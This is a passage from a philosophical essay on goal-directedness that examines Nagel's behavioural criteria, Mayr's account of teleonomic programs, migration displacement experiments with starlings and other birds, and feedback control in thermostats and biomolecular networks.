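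This removes the need for a signal from the goal, but it does not fix the behavioural definition. Platelets may behave the same way in a healthy blood vessel as in a cut one, but clotting is a mistake only in the healthy one. Hill and colleagues say that a goal-directed action must occur when, and only when, it is required, and they concentrate on survival goals such as feeding the body's tissues. Whether clotting is right or wrong therefore depends on what the organism needs. It is unclear how this standard would apply to a torpedo, which has no survival goals.

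### The cat at the mousehole

Scheffler also imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be waiting for a mouse, but it would crouch the same way if it were waiting for something else. With a real cat, we might assume that we don't yet know its goal and keep watching. But if a goal is only a pattern of behaviour, and the behaviour fits several goals equally well, then there is no further fact about which goal the cat has.

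The natural reply is to include what the cat would have done. On this view, its crouching is directed at catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, adjusting its movements as necessary. Tugby points out that philosophers have tried to define dispositions such as fragility and solubility in the same way, and have run into the same kinds of counterexample.

In one kind of case, testing for a property removes it. A wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, called an electro-fink, that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but no current would flow on contact. Similarly, the cat might be waiting for a mouse while its owner is ready to offer it salmon as soon as a mouse appears. The cat would then abandon the mouse. The philosopher Lowell Nissen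 used such a case against Nagel in 1981, more than a decade before Martin's example. In Nissen's case, someone has the goal of unlocking a door but would give up on seeing an intimidating lock.

David Lewis tried to save the analysis of dispositions by requiring that the object keep the relevant internal property for long enough. We could similarly require that the cat keep certain psychological and physical properties until it has had time to catch the mouse. If we described these as the properties that give it the goal of catching a mouse, the definition would be circular. Even if we can describe them differently, other counterexamples remain.

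Sometimes an outside influence blocks the result without changing anything inside the system. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent it. A bird of prey may likewise be trying to kill, but its prey may cast strange shadows that always spoil its aim. In other cases, the result comes about for the wrong reason. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that is not fragile, but makes such an irritating noise when struck that someone nearby tears it apart. Under the simple definition, the dish counts as fragile because it would break if struck. Scheffler's cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so by the same reasoning its crouch in front of the mousehole would count as directed at cream.

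Woodfield considered adding the condition that there are no obstacles. But nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the result, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

These counterexamples undermine the claim that having a goal *consists in* such facts about hypothetical behaviour, but the tests are still useful. A chemist can find out whether a powder is soluble by putting it in water, even without a perfect definition of solubility. Similarly, we would still learn something about what the cat wants by offering it a mouse one day and cream another.

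Tugby suggests reversing the explanation: goal-directedness may be a real property of certain complex systems, a kind of power, that explains what they would do. A system could then have a goal without ever reaching it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This fits cases of failure well, but it does not show whether Wiener or Mayr is right. A glass is fragile because of its material and structure, and something about the cat must likewise explain why it would chase a mouse. That could be a program, a feedback loop or both.

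### Looking inside

Okasha concludes that it is better to appeal directly to internal factors, as Mayr did, than to behaviour. He argues that no version of Nagel's approach can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal and also allow for goals that are missing or never reached. These requirements also conflict, because requiring a system to reach its goal excludes the salmon, while dropping that condition makes many more end states candidates for what the salmon was trying to reach.

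He also argues that persistence and plasticity describe much human behaviour poorly, since people pursue something briefly, lose interest and do something else. He thinks we call their behaviour goal-directed because of what they have in mind, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature. This argument is weaker, because someone who tries three keys before giving up has persisted for a while, and Nagel asked for persistence only within limits.

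Nagel preferred behaviour as the criterion because we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program. Okasha replies that this confuses how we recognise something with what makes it what it is. A doctor may recognise measles by the rash, but the disease is measles because of the virus that causes it.

Goal-directed systems may, however, have no internal mechanism in common. A tadpole's development, a salamander's regrowth of a limb and a salmon's journey home have different explanations, and Okasha suggests that we may group them together only because they all remind us of someone consciously pursuing an aim. Nagel and Mayr both assumed they could tell which cases were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those judgements. If Okasha is right, the marble doesn't count as goal-directed only because it doesn't seem to us to be trying to do anything. He thinks the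 view that the grouping reflects more than this resemblance is defensible only if the systems share some internal mechanism, and he considers an inner representation of the end a more promising candidate than Mayr's program.

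## Mayr's account: purpose as control by a program

Mayr held that goal-directed processes have a common internal mechanism, a program. He developed the idea in essays published between 1961 and 1992, and his revisions changed which things he counted as having goals.

### The definition

In 1961 Mayr called whole systems teleonomic, but by 1974 he applied the word only to processes and behaviour. He reasoned that having a goal implies activity, whereas a system can be static (Junger 1993, *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*). Nahas relates Mayr's example of a torpedo, which can pursue a ship once it is running but is not purposive while it is in storage.

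Mayr calls behaviour teleonomic when it is guided by a program and depends on an end point that is "foreseen in the program". The end point may be a bodily structure, a physiological function, a place that a migrating animal reaches, or an act that completes the behaviour, such as eating. Mayr uses "foreseen" to mean only that the program already contains the information that specifies the end point, not that the program has a mind.

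Mayr also says that a program is a set of instructions, not a description of a situation. This fits badly with his view that it contains a blueprint of the goal, because instructions need not include a description of what they produce. A cook who had never seen a cake could follow a recipe for one. The French biologist François Jacob, who helped to introduce the idea of a genetic program, avoided the problem. In a 1979 television interview quoted in *The “Genetic Program”* (Peluffo, 2015), he said that human chromosomes hold instructions for making the molecules of an adult at the right times and places, but no full description of the adult. If Jacob was right, nothing in the chromosomes has to correspond to the goal as a whole, and the goal is "coded in the program" only in the sense that following the instructions leads to it.

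Mayr did not think it mattered where a program came from. When the philosopher David Hull called Mayr's definition historical, Mayr objected that a program could come from slow selection, a single lucky mutation or learning, and that the process it controls would be teleonomic in every case. His definition also excludes the equipment that carries out a program. A deer needs keen senses and strong muscles to escape a predator, but they do not make its flight goal-directed. Mayr put feedback in the same category. Embryos are constantly in danger of going off course, and innumerable feedback devices bring them back, but he thought these devices only help carry out the program, as a thermostat only maintains the temperature a person has set.

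### Closed, open and somatic programs

Mayr calls a program closed if the DNA contains complete instructions. He thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects and lower invertebrates came from closed programs. An open program leaves room for information that the animal acquires during its life. A gosling's program for following is open, because the gosling has to learn from experience what to follow. In 1961 Mayr contrasted the gosling with a young cowbird, which grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow. As soon as the cowbird leaves its foster parents, it seeks out other cowbirds, although it has never seen one. It inherits the ability to recognise its own kind, whereas the gosling inherits only the capacity to acquire that ability. Some invertebrates also have open programs. A solitary wasp, for example, learns where its nest is.

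Mayr held that some programs are outside the DNA. When a male turkey displays to a hen, his movements are controlled not directly by his DNA but by a somatic program, meaning one in the body rather than the genes, in his central nervous system. The genetic program directed the construction of this somatic program as the turkey developed, but the somatic program now works independently. Mayr extended the idea to embryos, regarding each stage as a somatic program for the next. For example, the embryos of four-limbed animals form gill arches, and he suggested that natural selection has kept them because their loss would disrupt later development.

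### Dice, clocks and computers

Mayr's 1974 definition covered some very simple devices. He suggested that the simplest program might be the weight inside a loaded die, and said that the makers of a clock program it to strike on the hour. Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, quotes Mayr as saying that he deliberately chose the definition to avoid drawing a line between organisms and machines. By 1992, after critics had objected to the wider use of "teleonomic", Mayr did draw that line, saying that human artefacts were "only analogs" because truly teleonomic activity depends on having a program.

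In the same essay, however, Mayr claims a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists, and repeats that the origin of a program is irrelevant. Vitale finds this paradoxical, because Mayr excludes machines from a category that he defines with a term from computing. Borrowing the term does not by itself commit Mayr to including machines, just as calling the heart a pump does not commit biologists to counting bicycle pumps as organs. But a computer running a program seems to meet every condition in his definition. The fact that an engineer wrote the program does not exclude it, because Mayr says that origins do not matter.

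Mayr may have meant to exclude only artefacts that have no real program. On this reading the die no longer qualifies, because a weight is not a code, but the computer still does. That would fit his 1961 statement that a programmed computer could act purposefully. This reading makes the account consistent, but it has an odd result for torpedoes. The circuit that steered the Mark 24 contained no stored instructions, while a later torpedo could do the same job in software. Both would chase a ship in the same way, but only the second would be teleonomic. Unless stored instructions otherwise affect what a torpedo can do, it is hard to see why they should decide whether it has a goal.

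### Is the definition circular?

Mayr defines a teleonomic process in terms of a program, and a program in terms of a goal. If we put the second definition into the first, a teleonomic process is one that owes its goal-directedness to information that leads it toward a goal.

This is not a fault if we already know which processes are goal-directed. The definition then adds a fact about their cause, just as we can define a bacterial infection as an illness caused by bacteria without also defining illness. But Mayr also uses programs to explain why a bird's arrival in its winter quarters is a goal while a river's arrival at the sea is only an end, so he cannot take the notion of a goal for granted.

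Mayr's 1974 wording avoids the circularity. It defines a program as "coded or prearranged information" that leads a process toward "a given end", which he changed to "a goal" in 1992. But in the 1974 definition, only the phrase "coded or prearranged information" can exclude the river. Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, finds the meaning of that phrase far from obvious and argues that without it the definition would fit any law of nature, such as the law of gravity, which also controls a process and leads it toward a given end.

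"Prearranged" does not help much, because someone who puts a bowl under a marble has arranged in advance where the marble will stop, just as someone who loads a die has arranged how it will land. "Coded" is more promising. In a code, the connection between a sign and its effect could have been different under the same laws of nature, which is not true of the connection between a river bed's shape and the water's path. DNA works roughly like a code. Three chemical units in a row stand for one amino acid, but a cell with different translating molecules could read the same three units as a different amino acid.

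But the genetic code specifies the order of amino acids in proteins. It does not specify a frog or winter quarters, so these goals are not coded in the sense that a protein is. This was easy to overlook in 1961, when the modern meaning of "genetic code" was not yet established. Peluffo notes that Mayr used "program" and "code" interchangeably.

Mayr considered the complaint that he had merely moved the difficulty from the word "teleological" to the word "program". He replied in 1974 that a program, however defined, is material and exists before the process starts. This deals with backward causation, but it does not distinguish goals from other ends, because the shape of a bowl is also material and exists before the marble moves.

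Hulswit doubts that a program is material. The same information can exist in different materials, so he thinks only its carrier is material. This objection is less serious, because Mayr needs only a particular carrier, such as the DNA in a particular egg, to exist before the egg develops.

### Nagel's objections

Nagel argued in 1977 that the program view gives the wrong answer in particular cases, such as the knee jerk, the kick that follows a tap below the kneecap. He thought the body has a program for it, but that nobody would call it goal-directed. Mayr counted some reflexes as teleonomic, such as the closing of the eyelid when something approaches the eye. But he thought the knee jerk was probably an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as heart sounds are irrelevant to the working of the heart.

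The knee jerk is a poor example, because it is part of a reflex that resists the stretching of a muscle and helps people to stay upright. The doctor's hammer only sets it off artificially. A genetic program also cannot be what distinguishes the knee jerk from the blink, since genes contribute to the wiring of both. Mayr distinguishes them by their usefulness, and hopes that a neurophysiologist will examine the better-known reflexes for their adaptive value. But usefulness is not part of his definition. If a blink is goal-directed because it protects the eye, then Mayr is classifying it by its benefit rather than by its program.

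Nagel also asked why radioactive decay should not count as programmed. Mayr replied that all uranium decays by the same law, and he distinguished a program from the inherent properties of a substance. Even a large molecule has inherent properties, he wrote, but these are not by themselves a program, which requires a combination of molecules and other organic components. He asked whether anyone could explain a computer by natural laws alone, without mentioning information or instructions. This is his best answer to Nagel, because someone who knew every law that governs a computer's circuits might still not know that it was sorting a list of names. However, the computer is one of the artefacts that he had just demoted to analogues. His answer also implies that a strand of DNA, which is a large molecule, is not a program by itself.

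The clock raised a different problem. According to Okasha, Nagel argued that excluding every process that reaches its end automatically would also exclude the clock, which Mayr wanted to include. Mayr did not answer this directly in 1992, but by then he had stopped counting artefacts as teleonomic, so he no longer needed to include the clock. The argument still applies to organisms because, as Hulswit points out, Mayr called teleonomic processes "strictly causal and mechanistic", which makes them as automatic as the fall of a stone. Mayr therefore has to rely entirely on the presence of a program to distinguish them, which again raises the question of what counts as a program.

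Nagel's main objection was that nobody observes these programs. Okasha rightly replies that this concerns how we detect goals, not what makes them goals, but his reply shows only that Mayr's view could be true. Geneticists inferred that genes existed from the ratios of traits in offspring, long before anyone knew what genes were made of, and the inference was good because it predicted the results of new crosses. Inferring a program from a bird's behaviour and then using it to explain the same behaviour predicts nothing new, so Mayr needs evidence for the program other than that behaviour.

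### The genome as a program

Molecular biology seemed to provide that evidence. In June 1961, a few months before Mayr's first essay on the subject, Jacob and his colleague Jacques Monod published a review of years of work on gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium makes large amounts of the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is available. At other times, the product of a regulator gene keeps the enzyme genes switched off. Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains blueprints for proteins, a coordinated program for making them, and the means of controlling its execution. Peluffo notes that they drew firm conclusions only about bacteria and offered the extension to embryos as speculation. Mayr made a broader claim in 1982, writing that "all manifestations of development and life are controlled by genetic programs".

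The lactose system does not fully fit Mayr's account. Mayr requires the program to initiate the goal-directed process, but here the genes provide a ready response and the arrival of the sugar sets it off. Okasha argues more generally that what genes do often depends on triggers and conditions in the environment. Vitale gives the example of methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects whether genes are active. The signals involved can come from other parts of the cell or from other cells in the embryo, and conditions outside the organism can influence them.

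Dependence on the environment does not refute Mayr by itself. Computer programs also depend on input, and in 1961 he compared organisms to a computer programmed to respond appropriately to various inputs. The problem is harder when the input determines which end the process reaches. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg develops into a male or a female. We could say that the genome contains both programs and the temperature selects one, or equally that the genome and the temperature produce the result together and neither contains it. Okasha thinks that Mayr, by preferring the first kind of description, gives genes priority over the environment before looking at the evidence.

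Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of science, found ambiguities in the idea of a genetic program. One, Nahas explains, is that biologists treat genes as both the controllers and what is controlled. Genes switch other genes on and off, so the program would have to run itself. Jacob and Monod's description makes this confusion easy, because it places both the program and the means of controlling its execution in the genome. In a computer the two are separate, and a program on a disc does nothing until a processor runs it. Similarly, DNA alone in a test tube does not build an organism.

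Keller argued in 2000 that we could also see the cell as the program and the DNA as data. A liver cell and a nerve cell contain almost the same DNA but make different proteins from it, much as two computer programs can do different things with the same file. Mayr's remark that a program needs a combination of molecules fits this view, as does a passage he quotes from the cell biologist E. B. Wilson, who wrote in 1925 that the way an egg divides depends on the egg's prior organisation. Wilson assumed that this organisation was a material configuration, though almost nothing was known about its nature. Such an organisation is material and exists beforehand, as Mayr requires, but it belongs to the egg as a whole. If Mayr located the program there, he would avoid Keller's first objection, but he could no longer rely on the genetic code to show that a program differs from a river bed.

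Nahas considers another of Keller's ambiguities more serious. A computer program has a purpose because someone designed it for that purpose. Nobody designed DNA, and Mayr insists that natural selection has no goals, so the comparison with computers does not explain where the genome's purpose comes from.

Mayr could answer that the origin of a program is irrelevant, but then he would have trouble describing errors. When a program crashes, we call the crash a bug because the programmer wanted something else. Suppose a mutation makes an embryo stop developing early. The mutated DNA is its only genetic program, so on Mayr's definition the early stop should be the embryo's goal. Bedau raised the same problem about a thermostat that jams at 35 degrees. Mayr could say that the real goal is the one for which selection favoured the original program, but then he would be relying on the history he had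 called irrelevant.

"Program" can also mean a schedule. According to Peluffo, the historian of biology Michel Morange suggested that Jacob and Monod may have had this sense in mind, as in the programme of a conference or the sequence of steps before a rocket launch. Genes become active in a certain order as an embryo develops, and calling this order a program avoids most of Keller's objections. But this sense would not help Mayr much, because a schedule lists what happens and when without explaining why the last item is a goal.

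### Do open and somatic programs save the idea?

Open programs seem to answer the objection about the environment, since they take in information from outside. Such programs are common, although Nagel found the notion obscure and Vitale says that it has no counterpart in cybernetics and makes no sense in the information sciences. A navigation program, for example, contains instructions for finding a route but has no destination until the driver enters one. The example makes Mayr's notion clear enough, but it also reveals a problem, because the destination is the goal and the original program doesn't contain it.

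Similarly, once a gosling has imprinted, something in its brain identifies the object it follows. That something is material and exists before the bird next sets off, so Mayr's answer to the problem of backward causation still works. But the genome supplied a way of acquiring a goal, not the identity of the object.

Mayr can still claim that inheritance limits what can fill the blank. In 1961 he stressed that even open programs specify what an animal can learn, at what stage of life, and how long it will remember. This claim has some content, because a gosling that imprinted equally well at any age and on any object would count against it. But the wider the range of goals an animal can acquire, the less its inherited program explains. Someone who decides to collect stamps, for example, has no inherited instructions about stamps. Mayr mostly left conscious human purposes out of his discussion,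 and Okasha thinks the program view cannot easily explain why they count as goal-directed.

Somatic programs put the idea of a program at greater risk of becoming empty. The turkey's program is plausible because a definite part of the bird, its nervous system, organises the display. But if each stage of an embryo is a program for the next, "program" means little more than a present state that affects what happens later. A river bed also fits that description, since the channel cut this year guides where the water will cut next year. Mayr went further and suggested that adapted features of the body might count as somatic programs because they carry out teleonomic activities. The deer's legs would then be a program, although he had said that the definition should exclude such equipment.

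In this very wide sense, even the Mark 24 has a program, because its hydrophones, circuit and rudder are a material arrangement that exists before the launch and leads it to a ship. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could have agreed that every feedback loop depends on such an arrangement, so Mayr's view would not conflict with theirs. If "program" means complete instructions in the DNA, the two views do conflict, but Mayr's is then doubtful for much of the behaviour he wanted to explain.

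The turkey's display suggests a more useful sense of "program" between these two. A program could be an identifiable structure in the nervous system that produces an organised sequence of movements without outside signals guiding each one. Biologists can look for such a structure by cutting off those signals and seeing whether the behaviour continues.

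## Animal experiments that separate stored instructions from correction

In the 1930s, the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen studied how greylag geese retrieve eggs. When a goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck over it, puts the underside of her beak behind it and pulls it in. Eggs don't roll straight, so she also moves her beak from side to side to keep the egg on course. *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) describes how they separated the two movements by removing the egg after the goose had started. She went on pulling as if the egg were still there, but the sideways movements stopped.

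### The pull and the balancing

The sideways movements are negative feedback. When the egg slips left, the beak follows it and brings it back, and without an egg there is nothing to correct. The pull is the stored part. Seeing the egg sets it off, and it runs to its end whether or not the egg is still there. Lorenz called movements like the pull fixed patterns. All members of a species perform them the same way, which suggested to him that animals inherit the order in which their muscles act.

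The egg experiment does not show that the pull is inherited. Geese might all pull alike because they have all practised on similar eggs. *Ethology* (1964), which reviews the objections to Lorenz and Tinbergen, says that Lorenz gave many readers the impression that all behaviour must be either innate or learned. Mayr's account does not require the pull to be innate, because he allowed for learned programs.

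Removing the egg removes only the signals that come from the egg. The goose can still feel the position of her neck, and this feedback may regulate the pull, much as signals from the muscles and joints guide a hand to a pencil. The pull may therefore depend on feedback even though it doesn't depend on the egg.

Both accounts can describe the result. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could treat the pull like the snake's strike, as purposeful behaviour without feedback from the target, and the balancing as ordinary feedback. Mayr could call the pull the program and the balancing a device that helps carry it out. But neither movement alone seems to contain the goal of getting the egg into the nest. The balancing keeps the egg in line with the beak and would do so equally well if the goose were pushing the egg away, and the pull brings the beak back with or without an egg.

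The goal is easier to see when the goose fails. If the egg rolls away from her, she returns to the nest, sees the egg still outside and repeats the whole movement. An egg outside the nest thus produces behaviour that tends to put it back, which forms a slower feedback loop around the stored pull. *Ethology* makes the related argument, against Lorenz and Tinbergen, that many behaviour sequences end when the animal meets a certain situation rather than when it has performed a certain act.

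Even so, the sight of any egg outside the nest may set off the pull, without the goose comparing her nest with a stored picture of a full one. The trigger may also be crude, since gulls and many other ground-nesting birds try to incubate rounded objects that are not eggs.

### Starlings flown to Switzerland

Migration is a better test of Mayr's view because he used it as a standard example of programmed behaviour. In the passages Junger collected, a bird starting its migration is the first of several animals that Mayr says act purposefully because they "have been programmed to do so".

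The Dutch ornithologist Albert Perdeck investigated what information migrating starlings have stored. Each October and November from 1948 to 1957, his team caught and ringed starlings passing through the dunes near The Hague. The team flew 11,247 of the birds about 600 km to Basel, Zürich and Geneva, and usually released them within a day of capture. The transported birds included 7,460 juveniles on their first autumn migration and 3,787 adults that had made the journey before.

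These starlings normally winter in the Low Countries, northern France and the British Isles. From The Hague, most of that area lies to the west and southwest, but from Switzerland it lies to the northwest. A displaced bird that kept its old heading would end up in southern France or Spain, while a bird trying to reach the usual area would have to turn northwest.

In *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations*, Pot, Visser and colleagues (2024) digitised Perdeck's records and counted 258 of the juveniles and 101 of the adults as later found and reported. To estimate directions, they used only birds found in the same autumn or winter and more than 50 km from the release point. The displaced juveniles had travelled in an average direction of 237 degrees, where 180 is south and 270 is west, compared with 220 degrees for juveniles released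 in the Netherlands. The displaced juveniles had roughly kept their heading and spent the winter in the wrong region. Adults found in winter averaged 293 degrees, toward the usual area.

The adult result comes from only 12 birds. Another 12 adults, found in autumn, had travelled in an average direction of 211 degrees, much as the juveniles did. Pot and colleagues infer that adults at first kept their old direction and took up to several weeks to correct it. Ring recoveries can't confirm this for any one bird, because they show only where it started and where someone found it.

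A more serious difficulty is that starlings travel in flocks, so the young birds might have joined local starlings and followed them. Perdeck acknowledged that he had no reliable information about the local birds' direction. Berdahl, Kao and colleagues favoured this explanation in *Collective animal navigation and migratory culture* (2018), arguing that the tendency to follow others had overridden the young starlings' innate control of their route.

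Pot and colleagues tested this explanation with old Swiss ringing records. Local starlings flew on a more southerly heading, about 214 degrees, and regularly crossed the Mediterranean to North Africa, which none of the displaced juveniles appear to have done. Juveniles released with equal numbers of adults also went the same way as those released without them. This makes copying after release unlikely. Pot (2025) has since posted data for a correction that leaves the paper's conclusions unchanged.

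The young starlings could still have learned their heading before Perdeck caught them, since they had probably been flying with experienced birds. The experiment therefore shows that they kept a direction but doesn't show that they inherited it. Other species provide better evidence for inheritance. Chernetsov and Utvenko (2025), in *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, describe caged, hand-reared German garden warblers that changed their preferred direction during the season, roughly as wild ones do on their journey. Blackcaps from western Germany migrate southwest and those from eastern Austria migrate southeast. When researchers crossed the two, the hybrids preferred a direction in between.

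These crosses give Mayr some of the independent evidence he needed, because a theory of inherited headings can predict what the offspring of a new cross will do. The results vary between crosses. Willow warbler hybrids in Sweden mostly take one parent's route or the other's, and two regions of the genome largely determine which.

### When to stop

A bird needs more than a heading to know where to stop. The usual theory, which biologists call "clock and compass", is that the bird also follows a schedule, flying in one direction for a set number of days and then perhaps in another for a set number more. If that were the whole program, a young starling would stop when its time ran out, whatever the land below looked like.

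Perdeck (1964), in *An experiment on the ending of autumn migration in starlings*, tested this by flying 2,703 juveniles from the Netherlands to Barcelona. The Ebro valley, where many starlings spend the winter, begins about 150 km to the southwest. He divided the birds by date of capture. Those caught by 23 October were still in the first half of their migration, while those caught later had completed most of it. He compared them with juveniles released in the Netherlands and in Switzerland, where starlings survive the winter only if it is mild. The table gives the share of winter recoveries made within about 300 km of the release point.

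| Place of release | Early migrants | Late migrants |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 36% | 64% |
| Barcelona | 44% | 100% |
| Switzerland | 14% | 6% |

The late birds stopped on good wintering ground, but the early birds did not, and many of them flew on to southwestern Spain. Both groups flew for longer than usual when the ground was poor. A simple timer cannot explain this, because late birds caught at the same stage of their journey stopped near Barcelona but flew on from Switzerland.

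The Barcelona releases produced only 16 early and 13 late recoveries. Perdeck discarded another 15 because the date or place was uncertain, as Spanish bird catchers travelled around the country in winter and mixed up the rings. The early and late birds also came from different populations. The early ones bred mainly in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and the late ones further north and east, so inherited differences may explain part of the contrast between them.

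If Perdeck was right, a young starling's program contains a direction, a period during which the bird will not stop, and some way of recognising suitable ground. On that account, the young birds in the Swiss experiment compensated for being over poor ground but not for being too far southeast of their usual winter quarters. Whether they were persistent, in Nagel's sense of making up for disturbances, therefore depends on whether the end state we test is reaching suitable ground or reaching those winter quarters.

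### Other displaced birds

Experiments with some other species gave results like Perdeck's. Researchers moved white-crowned sparrows 3,700 km from Washington State to New Jersey and tracked them by radio from small aircraft. The eight adults headed roughly west-southwest, which compensated for the move, while the nine juveniles flew nearly due south. In an earlier experiment, researchers moved 507 hooded crows 750 km west during their spring migration. The crows settled in an area parallel to their normal breeding range. Neither young nor old birds compensated for the move, so experience does not always lead to correction.

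Young birds of some other species do correct for being moved. Chernetsov and Utvenko report that researchers took young cuckoos 1,800 km east from the Baltic coast to Kazan, and the birds returned to their species' normal route. Cuckoos grow up in the nests of other species, so they could not have learned the route from their parents. Young whitethroats, garden warblers and willow warblers also compensated for a move of about 1,100 km from Denmark to the Faroe Islands.

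The Danish ornithologist Jørgen Rabøl has argued for decades that such birds inherit something like the coordinates of their destination or stopping places. Chernetsov and Utvenko prefer a weaker explanation, that they inherit a series of beacons, such as the strength or angle of the Earth's magnetic field at certain points on the way. In one experiment, young thrush nightingales in Sweden put on more fat when researchers exposed them to the magnetic field found in northern Egypt, the last stop before the Sahara.

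A beacon isn't necessarily a goal, since a nightingale could inherit a tendency to eat more in a certain magnetic field without inheriting a tendency to seek it out. The cuckoos are a stronger case for a goal because their changes of course brought them back to the route. They may have stored the route as a series of places to reach, in which case it contains several goals.

The evidence for beacons is patchy. When the same group repeated the nightingale experiment, the magnetic treatment made a difference in early August but not two weeks later, when all the birds fattened regardless of treatment. Northern wheatears reacted the opposite way, gaining less fuel in fields that simulated progress along their route. Chernetsov and Utvenko note that most of these results come from different species and that other research groups have often not checked them. The cuckoos and the Faroe birds still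 show that what holds for young starlings does not hold for all young migrants.

### Storing a goal and storing a route

The displacement experiments distinguish a stored place from a stored route. Suppose that a bird normally starts at *s* and spends the winter at *g*, and that an aircraft moves it by *m*. A bird that has stored only the journey from *s* to *g* will make the same journey from its new position and end up at *g* + *m*, missing by exactly the distance it was moved. A bird that has stored *g* has to make a different journey, and it can work out which only if it has some information about where it is. In general, the bird will end up at

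*g* + (1 − *c*)*m*

where *c* is the fraction of the displacement that it corrects. For a pure route *c* is 0, and for a bird that reaches its usual place *c* is 1. Perdeck's juveniles were close to 0, and his adults were much closer to 1 by midwinter.

Even at *c* = 0, the young starling corrects its flight. If a gust turns it, it has to turn back to its heading, using the sun or the Earth's magnetic field as a compass. That is negative feedback, but it maintains a direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues can therefore explain how the young bird steers, but they can't say that it is steering toward its winter quarters, because its distance from them doesn't affect what it does. An adult flying beside it out of the Netherlands may be doing something quite different. The adult's correction does depend on its winter quarters. No signal from England reaches a starling in Switzerland, so the adult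 must carry something that takes the signal's place.

Mayr has to say what the young bird's goal is. If the goal is wherever the program ends, the displaced juveniles reached it in Spain, and a goal is just the program's last stage. If the goal is the usual winter quarters, the program does not contain it. Mayr cannot appeal to natural selection here, because he called a program's history irrelevant.

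Mayr's best option is to say that the goal is suitable wintering ground. The program could contain a test for such ground, and Perdeck's Barcelona results suggest that it does. But the evidence that the birds are seeking suitable ground, rather than merely stopping on it, is that they keep flying when they don't find it. This makes correction more important than Mayr admitted. He called feedback devices "of minor consequence", but in the same essay he wrote that a teleonomic program controls a process that "must allow for internal and external disturbances".

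A program could have a goal even if it didn't allow for disturbances. Suppose a crew enters a target's coordinates into a missile's computer, the computer works out the launch angle, and nothing steers the missile after launch. The missile can't correct its path, but the stored target determines that path. A music box also follows stored instructions to the end, but its last note is not a goal, since nothing in the box selects the earlier notes because they lead to it.

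The young starling's heading is more like the music box in this respect. Natural selection matched the heading to a wintering area over many generations, but the bird doesn't work out the heading from the area. The same is true of the goose's pull. To find out whether a stored goal guides behaviour, one would have to change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes too, as psychologists do with rewards in the outcome devaluation test.

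Perdeck's juveniles underwent something like this change by accident. In spring, almost all of those found were back in the normal breeding range. But in their second autumn, according to Newman and Warter (1960), in *Recent Literature*, they tended to return to the abnormal region where they had spent their first winter. They now seemed to be aiming for a particular place. No inherited program could have specified that place, because they had first reached it by following their usual heading from an airport in Switzerland.

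## How a feedback loop fixes the value it steers toward

Every negative feedback loop needs a value to steer toward, such as the young starling's heading. A separate part of the loop may set this value, or it may result from the speeds of chemical reactions. Other systems return to a steady level without comparing that level with anything. "Feedback alone" could mean any of these arrangements, and they have different implications for Mayr's claim that the goal must exist beforehand.

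### The thermostat

An old-fashioned room thermostat contains a strip of two metals, one of which expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as the temperature changes. In a cold room the strip touches an electrical contact, which completes a circuit and turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strip bends away from the contact and the heater goes off. Turning the dial up moves the contact, so the strip has to bend further to break the circuit.

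The strip is the sensor, and the position of the contact is the setting, or set point. The comparison is whether they touch. *The Things We Do*, in its chapter *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, describes the same parts in a car's cruise control, where the setting is an electrical signal. If the driver has chosen 65 miles an hour and the car is doing 70, a circuit subtracts one signal from the other and the engine gets less fuel. The device cannot detect a hill, a headwind or a heavy trailer, but it needs only the car's speed to adjust the fuel.

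A loop of this kind controls what it senses, which may not be what its owner cares about. A lamp under the thermostat warms the strip, so the heating shuts off while the rest of the room is still cold. If the strip bends as though the room were 2 degrees warmer than it is, the room will stay 2 degrees below the setting. The room's final temperature therefore depends on the sensor as well as the setting.

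### Why a loop can miss its own setting

A heater that is either on or off makes the temperature swing around the setting. Other heaters run harder the colder the room is. Let *r* be the setting, *y* the room's temperature and *T* the temperature outside, and suppose that the heater supplies *K* units of heat for every degree of error, while the room loses one unit for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. The room stops warming when the two are equal:

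*K*(*r* − *y*) = *y* − *T*, so *y* = (*Kr* + *T*)/(*K* + 1)

With a set point of 20 degrees, a *K* of 4 and outside air at 0 degrees, the room settles at 16. It cannot stay at 20 because the error would then be zero, and the heater would be off while the room kept losing heat. If the outside air cools to −5, the room settles at 15, so the loop has a definite set point that the room never reaches.

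Engineers solve this by making the heater respond to the sum of all past errors, a method they call integral control. As long as the room is too cold, the sum grows and the heater runs harder. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, so the temperature can settle only at 20 degrees, whatever the weather. Quanta Magazine (2019) illustrates this with a Lego robot that needs integral control to keep a constant distance from a booklet that someone moves by hand.

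### Two molecules that destroy each other

Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, showed that four chemical reactions would be enough to give a cell integral control, even though it has no dial and no circuit for subtracting one signal from another. Let *x* be the amount of X, the molecule that the loop regulates.

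- **Reference:** the cell makes a molecule Z₁ at a constant rate μ.
- **Measurement:** the cell makes a second molecule, Z₂, at the rate θ*x*, so more X means more Z₂.
- **Comparison:** Z₁ and Z₂ destroy each other in pairs.
- **Actuation:** whatever Z₁ remains promotes the production of X.

If *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the amounts of the two molecules, and η measures how readily they pair up, then on average (leaving random fluctuations aside)

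d*z*₁/d*t* = μ − η*z*₁*z*₂

d*z*₂/d*t* = θ*x* − η*z*₁*z*₂

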